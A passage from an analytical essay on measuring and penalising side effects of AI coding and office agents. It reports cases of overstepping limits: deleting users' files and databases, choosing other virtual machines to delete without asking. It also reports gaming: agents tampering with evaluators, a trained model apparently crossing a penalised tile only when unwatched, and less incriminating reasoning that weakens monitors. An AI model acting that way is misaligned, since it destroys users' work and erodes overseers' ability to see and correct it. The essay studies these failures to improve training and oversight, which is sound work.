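| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.83 | 0.44 |
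| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The rise from 0.66 to 0.90 doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because the models also differed in other ways. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose training the test was meant to check, scored only 0.05 above GPT-5.1-Codex. The largest jump came with GPT-5.3-Codex, when OpenAI also added instructions to the Codex command-line program telling the model to resolve conflicting edits with the user before continuing. OpenAI had already used the simulated user for GPT-5.2-Codex, so some of that jump may come from the instructions.

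The test changed in July 2026 with GPT-5.6, a family of three models of which Sol is the most capable. OpenAI had tested and deployed earlier models with extra prompting to make them cautious, but for GPT-5.6 it dropped this prompting and relied on training. It now says the test requires models to complete tasks without overwriting changes and data that testers have planted to cause trouble, and it added the score that also requires a correct result. The two columns of avoidance scores therefore don't form a single series. GPT-5.5 scores 0.90 in one and 0.88 in the other. OpenAI notes that it takes comparison scores from recent versions of older models, so the model may also have changed slightly.

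If the scores are shares of runs, Sol overwrote something in 17% of them and GPT-5.5 in 12%. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 still had the cautious prompting in this comparison. If it did, the difference may be due more to Sol not having that prompt than to any loss of learned restraint.

Both models completed the task correctly without overwriting anything in 44% of runs. Among the runs that overwrote nothing, Sol got about 53% of the tasks right and GPT-5.5 got 50%. Sol's slightly better work made up for its more frequent overwriting, so a developer who looked only at the combined score would see no difference between the models. The tasks are deliberately difficult, so these rates don't apply to everyday use.

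### Undoing its own changes after a long run

In a harder test, an agent must undo its own work at the end of a long run and leave the user's work unchanged. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 to do this, again with simulated user work to protect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives the first three rows of scores, and the GPT-5.5 card repeats them and adds the last.

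| Model | Reversed its own changes exactly | Preserved the user's work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 for avoiding destructive actions but only 0.08 for preserving the user's work here, lower than GPT-5.2-Codex. Learning not to revert a user's edits during a task clearly did not teach it to protect them during a clean-up. Excessive caution does not explain the result either, because a model reluctant to revert anything should have left the user's work in place along with its own changes.

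The model may instead have lost track of who had changed what. OpenAI says GPT-5.4 Thinking does much better at "tracking and reverting its operations", so some of the difficulty is probably due to limited ability rather than a lack of restraint. Between GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5, exact reversal, the requested task, improved from 0.18 to 0.52, while preservation of the user's work rose only from 0.53 to 0.57.

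OpenAI also compared these two models on recorded coding sessions by its own staff. Each model continued from the same points with simulated tools, and a monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, or took action when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of this misbehaviour was low severity, but it was more common in the model with the best avoidance score so far, which is another sign that the score covers only a small part of overreach.

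### The deletions of July 2026

Soon after GPT-5.6 Sol came out, several users reported that it had deleted their data. *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI, describes two of the worst cases. Matt Shumer, who founded the AI company OthersideAI, lost almost every file on his Mac. The developer Bruno Lemos lost his live application's entire database. He had asked Sol for a small set of test data to use on his own computer. Sol produced it, ran its tests, and then began cleaning up data without being asked. Lemos had made a manual backup an hour earlier.

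A few social media posts can't show how often this happened, but OpenAI investigated, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the explanation from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team. The deletions were most common when users had given Codex full access to the computer and switched off both the sandbox, which normally confines it to the project's folder, and an automatic review of risky actions. The model tried to redefine $HOME, a setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to point to a temporary folder. It made what Sottiaux called "an honest mistake" and deleted the personal folder instead.

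Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that OpenAI was working to remedy the problem by changing the instructions it gives the model, steering more users towards safer permission settings and adding safeguards. Sottiaux acknowledged that the deletions were undesirable even for users who had chosen to run without protection.

OpenAI had warned of a related tendency two weeks before the release. In coding work, Sol could be too eager to finish a task and could assume that it was allowed to do anything a user had not clearly prohibited. In one case inside the company, a user authorised Sol to delete remote virtual machines (computers simulated on a server) 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead without asking. It stopped their running processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that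 unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped when the user objected.

OpenAI repeated its comparison on recorded staff sessions and found that Sol took severity level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. This level covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored Sol's real use inside the company. The absolute rates stayed low, and OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence partly caused the increase.

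### Narrow restraint or faulty commands

These cases fit two explanations. Sol may have learned to protect only the edits in the files it was working on. Or it may have meant to do something harmless and run a command that did something else.

The virtual machine case fits the idea that the restraint is narrow. Sol failed to find its targets and picked other machines, rather than mistaking machine 5 for machine 1, so it was deciding what the user would permit. Training with a simulated user who edits a few files doesn't involve decisions like this. GPT-5.3-Codex's results on the clean-up test also suggest narrow restraint, since the protection disappeared even for the kind of edits the model had been trained to preserve.

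Faulty execution better explains the deleted personal folders, if OpenAI's account is right. An agent that uses a temporary folder has good reason to delete it afterwards. If the new value of $HOME doesn't take effect, the same command deletes the user's real home folder. Training the agent to pursue narrower goals, or to ask before deleting other people's files, would not help much, because it has misidentified the files as its own.

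The case of Lemos's database is harder to classify. Nobody asked for a clean-up, so starting one was overreach. But Sol may have thought it was cleaning a test database, in which case the overreach allowed that mistake to do damage. The explanation about $HOME doesn't obviously cover this case.

A penalty on bad intentions would miss the $HOME error, but a footprint penalty would deduct points for the lost files even if the agent had meant to delete something else. It would therefore favour attempts that checked the path first or never redefined $HOME. However, training can only discourage the error this way if the error occurs during training. Suppose it happens once in 10,000 attempts and training compares 16 attempts at a time. More than 99.8% of these groups would then contain no accident and provide no information about avoiding one, however heavy the penalty.

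The record would also have to cover files outside the project. Agents usually train on disposable computers, where the personal folder may be nearly empty and deleting it may break nothing. If the developers compare only the project's files, an agent that wipes the rest of the computer could get full marks. To train against the error, they would need tasks that call for a temporary folder, valuable files in the real personal folder, and a snapshot that includes both. A sandbox is simpler, since it blocks the command whether or not the model has learned to avoid this mistake.

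Sol's written reasoning could help distinguish the two explanations. If Sol writes that it will delete a temporary folder but its command removes something else, the fault is in execution. If it writes that it will delete the user's data, it has misjudged what it may delete. OpenAI found that Sol describes planned deletions and reversions more explicitly than GPT-5.5, which made them easier to catch with a monitor that reads only the reasoning. This finding is consistent with the claim that rewarding outcomes gives a model no reason to hide destructive plans, but it is weak evidence because so much else differed between the two models.

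### Fewer flags for GPT-6 Astra

The next generation, Astra, seems better than Sol at staying within what a user has authorised, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. In realistic browsing and office environments, OpenAI also found it significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lead to data loss or excessive access.

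These results don't show whether rewards for preserved state caused the improvement. OpenAI changed many parts of Astra's training, from the initial data mix to the final grading. Astra is also more likely to ask the user a question when the answer could change the result, and OpenAI tells developers that it may therefore stop where they expected it to continue. Asking first should prevent some damage like that done to the virtual machines.

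Part of the improvement could also come from how it was measured, because flags count only what monitors notice. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can control this reasoning better. Monitors that rely on the reasoning may therefore miss more. Astra also did better in OpenAI's other tests, so the improvement is probably real, but the damage may not have halved along with the flags. Comparing what the two models changed in those 54,000 tasks would give firmer evidence.

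### A supervisor who is sometimes absent

Company reports leave out too much to show how a penalty shapes behaviour, but small experiments can fill some of the gap. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike and colleagues, 2017) is a set of nine simple worlds in which an agent moves around a grid. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned these worlds into text so that a language model could read the grid and choose each move. In five of them, the *observed reward* that the agent receives differs from a *hidden reward* that also reflects what the designer wanted. Training uses only the observed reward.

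Only one of the nine, called Sokoban, is about side effects. As in the box-pushing world that Krakovna and colleagues used, the agent has to move a box out of its way, and some pushes can't be reversed. The observed reward ignores this and the hidden reward deducts points for it. Çağatan and Zhao tested four models without further training:

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
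| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.4 | 28.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.2 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 42.4 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 32.3 | 22.8 |

The highest possible score is about 45 for both rewards, and Çağatan and Zhao don't regard these gaps as large. But the average gap was exactly 10 points in three of the twenty batches of attempts and never larger, which would fit a fixed deduction of 10 for the worst kind of push. If so, models often left the box somewhere it couldn't be moved back from. Their instructions described the grid and the possible moves but no goals, rewards or safety rules, so they had little reason to avoid this. Çağatan and Zhao did not train any model on Sokoban, so the study can't show whether training makes side effects worse.

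Absent Supervisor, one of the worlds used for training, is more relevant to whether an agent's actions go unnoticed. The agent can take a short path across a penalised tile or a longer path around it. The observed reward deducts points for crossing the tile only when a supervisor is present, and the agent can see whether one is. The hidden reward deducts the points every time. The observed reward is therefore a noticed-action penalty whose chance of notice, p, is 1 when the supervisor is present and 0 otherwise, while the hidden reward penalises the tile as a footprint penalty would.

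Çağatan and Zhao trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. The table includes a second world, Boat Race, where the agent should complete laps but can collect points by stepping back and forth over one tile. The highest hidden reward is about 40 in Absent Supervisor and 50 in Boat Race.

| World and model size | Observed reward after training | Hidden reward after training |
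|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 1.5 and 3 billion | Far above the hidden reward | Near 0 |
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion | About 25 in two of three runs | About 10 in those runs |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | About 40 | About 25 |
| Boat Race, 7 and 14 billion | About 22 | Near 0 |

Before training, all four models scored between −50 and −63 on the hidden reward in Absent Supervisor. Training raised this score considerably, mainly because the models learned to reach the goal. The failure is that the observed reward rose much more. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models settle on a rewarding shortcut before they find the safe route, and that larger models do the same.

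The largest trained model, with 14 billion parameters, probably went round the tile when it was being watched and crossed it when it wasn't. Its observed reward was about 40, close to the maximum, which it could hardly have reached if the supervisor had kept penalising it. Its hidden reward was about 15 lower. GPT-5-mini had a gap of the same size, but its observed reward was only 28, and it took the short path whether or not a supervisor was present. If the trained model did change its route when watched, training taught it the behaviour that a penalty on noticed actions rewards. The evidence is thin, because the 14-billion-parameter runs ended before the scores had fully settled, and Çağatan and Zhao don't draw this conclusion.

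They also tried to get a model to find the safe route by rewarding individual steps, encouraging exploration, showing it more of its past moves and adding randomness to its choices. None of this worked, and too much randomness made the output incoherent. Footprint penalties could fail in the same way, since even a correct penalty can reinforce restraint only if some attempts in a group show it.

### The experiment nobody has published

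No published experiment appears to have trained the same model on the same tasks, with the same penalty weights, while varying only whether the penalty depends on what a grader notices or on what a record contains. OpenAI has not published results for a Codex model trained without the simulated user. The SafeLife experiments compared two footprint penalties. Çağatan and Zhao used the hidden reward only to measure behaviour, not in training.

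The Absent Supervisor world in "AI Safety Gridworlds" would be an easy place to start. Researchers could train one copy of each model on the observed reward and another on the hidden reward, then count how often each crosses the shortcut tile when no supervisor is present. If the argument for footprint penalties is right, the copy trained on the hidden reward will cross less often. Both copies should first see some examples of the longer route, so that neither fails only because it never tried that route.

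*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) has tasks that are closer to office work. In one, an agent should go through ten documents one at a time but can skim three at once. Skimming always lowers the hidden reward by 11 points, but the agent sees a penalty only when an auditor is watching. In another, the agent can overwrite the structure of a database in one step. This adds 2 points to the visible reward for speed and takes 10 from the hidden reward for irreversible data loss. The paper uses such tasks to discover safety rules from minimal warnings. The tasks already have both visible and hidden rewards, so the same comparison would need no new environment.

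## What full measurement costs

Test tasks with a hidden reward are easy to use because somebody has already decided what counts as damage and built a world where a program can detect it. For ordinary work, developers have to write down what each task allows, run every attempt in an environment they can inspect, and choose how heavily to penalise any other changes.

### Writing the allowed changes

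A grader can check for success without looking at most of the environment, but whoever lists the allowed changes has to settle questions that the user never raised. If a user asks an agent to move a meeting, someone must decide whether the agent may also notify the guests or update a linked ticket.

Templates reduce the work. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, each of the 47 templates specifies the permitted writes and yields four or five tasks with different names, data and wording. But an error in a template affects every task built from it. When Abrich planted the same kind of error in several variants of a template, the checker's verdict was the same for every variant in 107 of 109 cases.

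People also disagree about what an agent is allowed to change. The three outside judges who reviewed SABENCH's permissions answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings. They also judged whether the agent should have asked a question before acting. Where a clear majority agreed, they said it should have asked in only 10 of the 13 tasks labelled ambiguous in the benchmark, but also in 8 of the 48 labelled clear. An ambiguous task has an empty list of allowed changes, so if a task is wrongly labelled ambiguous, every write counts as a violation.

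Such disagreements matter less for comparing models than for training them, where each misjudged write changes a reward. If SABENCH counts only the writes that outsiders can see, the models stay in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean an identical order).

Many tasks also have several good results. If a user wants a meeting on Tuesday and five slots are free, a list of allowed changes copied from one reference solution penalises the agent for choosing any of the other four. The list should instead allow one new event in any free slot on Tuesday, which takes more programming and gives the list's author more chances to make a mistake.

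Language models can do some of this work. *TimeWarp* (2026), a test of web agents on old and new versions of websites, needed checks for 231 goals. A model drafted each check, along with three correct answers and three near misses. Another model then looked for answers that the check would wrongly accept or reject, and the researchers reviewed the cases it flagged. This process exposed five errors in the reference answers, and a model judges the answers for two subjective goals. These checks cover only an agent's answer, so deciding which changes an agent may make would probably need more human review.

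### Copies, snapshots and checks

Training that compares 16 attempts at a task needs 16 separate copies of the environment, because otherwise one attempt's changes could appear in another's record. *WebHarbor* (2026) provides such copies for web agents by building mirrors of real websites and starting each attempt from the same frozen data. *Sandman* (2026), a service that runs isolated environments for training, also grades code in a fresh container by default. Before grading, it checks whether settings such as network access, memory limit and time zone match the intended ones.

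Few measurements of the added running time exist. In tests on three machine-learning engineering tasks, agents tried to tamper with the evaluator in about half of the runs. Locking the evaluator stopped this but added about 25–31% to the median running time. That figure covers protecting the evaluator, not fully recording the environment.

The storage needed depends on what developers keep. Suppose the data for one task takes up 50 megabytes. Saving the final state of 16 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would take 800 gigabytes. Saving only the state differences would take far less space, but developers could not later recover a change that the comparison had ignored.

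Another option is to store the starting data and the agent's actions, then replay the actions to rebuild the final state. *AgentMercury* (2026), which generates simulated business environments, can do this because the same actions always have the same effects in those environments. Replay would be less reliable in environments like AppWorld, where two replays with matching databases still handled the same login token differently.

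*NFTBench* (2026) measured what two simpler checks miss compared with a full check that follows every step of a run. Its agents handle non-fungible tokens, which are digital certificates of ownership. The table shows how many runs the simpler checks accepted but the full check rejected.

| What the simpler check reads | Runs compared | Runs wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | 3,195 | 63 |
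| First and last states | 3,184 | 23 |

Of the 63 runs, 43 contained a forbidden approval, which lets another account move the owner's tokens. Comparing the first and last states caught most of these. Of the 23 runs that still passed, 16 carried out only part of a request that was meant to be all or nothing. The simpler checks raised a model's score by at most 0.031, so they may be good enough for a leaderboard. They are riskier as a reward, because they repeatedly miss the same kinds of violation.

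Developers cannot copy everything an agent might affect. A stand-in for a supplier can record the order an agent sends, but developers have to guess what the supplier would have done with it.

Checking can itself change the result. Abrich cites an anonymous 2026 submission, *The grader is an intervention*, in which more frequent grading turned 17 of 142 published AppWorld successes into failures. But checking only at the end can miss things, as it did with WorkArena's disappearing warning. Developers can avoid this trade-off by running each check on a separate copy, though this requires more copies.

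### Computing what stays within reach

Relative reachability compares how easily the agent can reach every possible state. An environment with 20 yes-or-no fields has about a million states and a trillion ordered pairs of states. Each extra field doubles the number of states and quadruples the number of pairs, so an exact calculation is infeasible for an office database.

Attainable utility replaces the full set of states with a chosen number of auxiliary goals. If the agent learns each goal separately, the computation required grows roughly in proportion to the number of goals. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, used 20 random goals in two small grid worlds, where a program could calculate the best possible result for each goal. They note that SafeLife is far too large for that calculation. In the earlier SafeLife experiments,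 learning the values for one goal took a million steps, so 20 goals would take 20 million at the same rate. Using fewer goals reduces computation but misses damage that affects none of them.

Inaction rollouts require further computation. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps, and after each one a program simulates two 20-step futures, one following the action and one following inaction. That makes 1,600 simulated steps. The agent does nothing in these futures, so they need no calls to the language model, but they need a simulator that predicts how everything else will develop.

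They can also misjudge actions that come in pairs. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an agent that jumps but cannot prepare to land, because the simulation stops it from acting. An office agent that took a server offline for an upgrade would likewise be penalised as if it meant to leave the server off. Lindner and colleagues suggest letting the agent follow its own policy in the simulation instead. In the 40-step example, that would require 800 extra decisions by the language model.

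### Choosing the penalty weight

If the penalty's weight is too low, the agent's behaviour doesn't change, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing. Lindner and colleagues, citing Armstrong and Levinstein, point out that the penalty may work only in a narrow range between the two.

In an invented example, an agent can do a task carefully or take a quicker route that makes one extra change. Without a list of allowed changes, the penalty also counts the four changes the task requires.

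| What the agent does | Task reward | Changes counted | Total at weight 0.3 | Total at weight 0.22 | Total at weight 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful work | 1 | 4 | −0.2 | 0.12 | 0.4 |
| Quick work | 1.2 | 5 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.45 |

Careful work scores highest only if the weight is between 0.2 and 0.25. A developer who starts with a high weight and halves it until the agent begins to work could skip this range, for example by going from 0.6 to 0.3 to 0.15. The agent would then switch from doing nothing to using the quick, careless method. Lindner and colleagues warn that any fixed step size can fail in this way.

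Listing allowed changes, such as the broken eggs in the omelette example, removes the upper limit on the weight. Careful work then scores 1 at any weight, and it beats quick work whenever the weight exceeds 0.2.

Adjusting a penalty's weight cannot correct a penalty that measures the wrong thing. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and loses points for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless gas. With a high weight on the penalty, the system shuts the plant down, and with a low one it can still choose the toxic reaction.

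Turner and colleagues offer a way to derive the weight instead of tuning it. In their model, called *delayed specification*, the agent starts with an imperfect goal, and at each step there is a probability p that people tell it the true one. Until then, it should pursue the reward it expects on average while staying able to achieve the other goals people might reveal. The right weight on lost ability is

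λ = p / (1 − p)

If people take 2 steps on average to correct the agent, p is 0.5 and the weight is 1. If they take 11 steps, the weight is 0.1, and if they take 101, it is 0.01. An agent that will soon receive a new goal has more reason to keep its options open. According to the paper's text, the penalty instead becomes more severe when correction comes later. But the formula is consistent with another of the paper's results, that an agent nobody will ever correct should maximise its expected reward.

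The formula replaces one difficulty with another, because developers have to specify which goals people might reveal and how likely each one is. The experiments don't test the formula either. They used a penalty weight of 0.01 from earlier work, and the agents received their new goal at step 10 in every run. An agent trained with the attainable-utility penalty did better than an unpenalised one on 78% of 1,000 random goals in one grid world, but only 49% in the other.

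Developers could also set a limit on violations and let the training program adjust the weight to meet it, as Overman and Bayati did with their overseers. Developers would still have to decide how much useful work to give up.

### What caution costs in finished work

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues measured a trade-off of this kind in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025). They gave 12 models 144 tasks. The tasks had simulated tools, such as bank accounts and door locks, and instructions that left out something important. In one, the user wants to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses. Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

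Telling the models they could quit raised safety by 0.17 on average. Telling them they must quit if they could not rule out harm or needed more information to act safely raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The table shows the effect of the stricter instruction on five of the models.

| Model | Tasks it quit | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | +1.22 | −0.02 |
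| GPT-4o | 58% | +0.97 | −0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | +0.29 | +0.06 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | +0.33 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | −0.04 | +0.03 |

The average understates how much caution reduced helpfulness, because most of the open models rarely quit and several scored slightly higher for helpfulness. Among the six proprietary models, helpfulness fell by about 0.10 on average. The tasks also favour quitting, because most of them contain a trap and the models were not very helpful to begin with. All of these models are now old, and the researchers changed the models' instructions rather than training them, so the figures don't show what a penalty weight would do.

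Success dropped more in SABENCH, where many tasks are safe to complete. The instruction to stop and ask before certain writes lowered three models' overall success by 13 to 17 percentage points. The 45 ambiguous tasks always count as successes, so the whole drop came from the other 70, where success fell by 21 to 27 points. GPT-5.4 went from succeeding on 65 of those 70 tasks to 46. Some of this loss is only delay, since a real user could have answered the agent's question and let it continue.

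*Task Success Is Not Enough* also tested a milder instruction, to list all intended writes before making them. It lowered overall success by only 2 to 7 points. Unauthorised writes fell for all three models, but the reduction was statistically clear only for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

### When the checker is wrong

A program that checks every change will sometimes give the wrong verdict. Suppose it accepts a good attempt with probability a and a bad one with probability b, and each accepted attempt earns 1 point. Good attempts then earn a − b more than bad ones on average. If a is 0.85 and b is 0.25, the difference is 0.6, compared with 1 for a perfect checker. The training signal is weaker but still favours good attempts.

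Abrich cites Rad and colleagues (2026), who found in a simplified model that training with a checker that makes random errors still produces the right behaviour, as long as the checker accepts good attempts more often than bad ones. Abrich also reports that Egashira and colleagues (2026) found that systematic errors can make training stall or collapse.

An average error rate can hide the difference. A checker might catch 95% of stray changes but never a duplicate payment request. For duplicates, a and b are equal, so training does not push the agent to avoid them. A count check fixed this gap in AppWorld, but only after someone had found it. In another study that Abrich cites, making half of the checkers in training too permissive lowered the model's true capability by 7 points.

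A strict checker can also reject good work. Abrich reports that Dong and colleagues (2026) examined 150 failed runs from five computer-use benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. If a checker always rejects one valid method, the agent will learn in training to avoid that method.

*ASCEND* (2026), which describes agents for scientific computing, shows how large such an error can be. A rule-based grader compared jobs written as structured specifications with jobs written as shell scripts. It could read a file path directly from a specification, but it often failed to follow the variables that held the same path in a script. The structured format initially scored forty points higher, but the difference disappeared when the researchers corrected the grader and rescored the saved work. If the original scores had been used as a training reward, the model would have learned to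 avoid scripts for no good reason.

Keeping the records makes such corrections possible. In *Signed RL Environments* (2026), a program computes the reward entirely from a signed record of the run, so developers can recompute the reward later without running the agent again. Recomputing corrects the scores but doesn't correct a model that has already trained on them.

### Combining graders with records

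A grader needs much less preparation for each new task. Developers can describe what they want in ordinary language, and the grader can take context into account, such as a support team expecting a comment on every linked ticket. Language models also make grading cheap. RAND, a US research organisation, found that its best single model grader did at least as well as a small group of non-experts, at a cost several orders of magnitude lower. But its graders scored written answers, and finding a side effect in a long run is harder.

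Developers can give the grader the record as evidence. In *sudo L7* (2026), a test of coding agents, a program collects the agent's edits and the test results and passes them to a grader. The program ignores the project's own settings for tracking files, so an agent cannot use them to hide an edit. This should make stray changes easier to notice, but the grader still has to recognise which edits were excessive.

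Developers can also use the record to evaluate the grader. *WebHarbor* trains agents on success judgments from GPT-4.1 and separately runs a program that can check the exact changes to the database. The program's result does not affect the reward, so developers can use it to see whether a rising reward reflects better work.

Making full records of only a random sample of runs could save money. The required sample size depends on how rare stray changes are. Suppose 4% of runs contain one and the grader notices a quarter of them. A sample of 1,000 runs would contain about 40 with a stray change, enough to estimate the grader's detection rate to within about 13 percentage points. A sample of 10,000 would narrow that to about 4 points. The best evidence for this approach comes from tests that compared a weak check with a stronger one. *AgentHorizon* found that graders usually failed to identify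 side effects that human reviewers had confirmed, and *NFTBench* counted what its simpler checks missed.

Developers can also base the penalty on a random sample of runs. If they fully check one run in ten and make the penalty ten times as heavy, an agent that makes one stray change, normally worth a deduction of 0.3 points, would lose 3 points if its run was checked and nothing otherwise. Hiding the change from the grader would not help the agent unless it could tell which runs developers would check. But rewards would vary much more between attempts, so the agent would need more attempts to learn the same restraint.

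Lindner and colleagues suggest using the penalty as a sign that the agent should ask its designer for feedback. An unusually large footprint would lead to a question instead of an automatic deduction. Developers would not have to foresee every allowed change, and people would spend their time on cases the rules didn't cover. But the footprint measure would still have to register the change, and a harmful change with a small footprint would not prompt a question.
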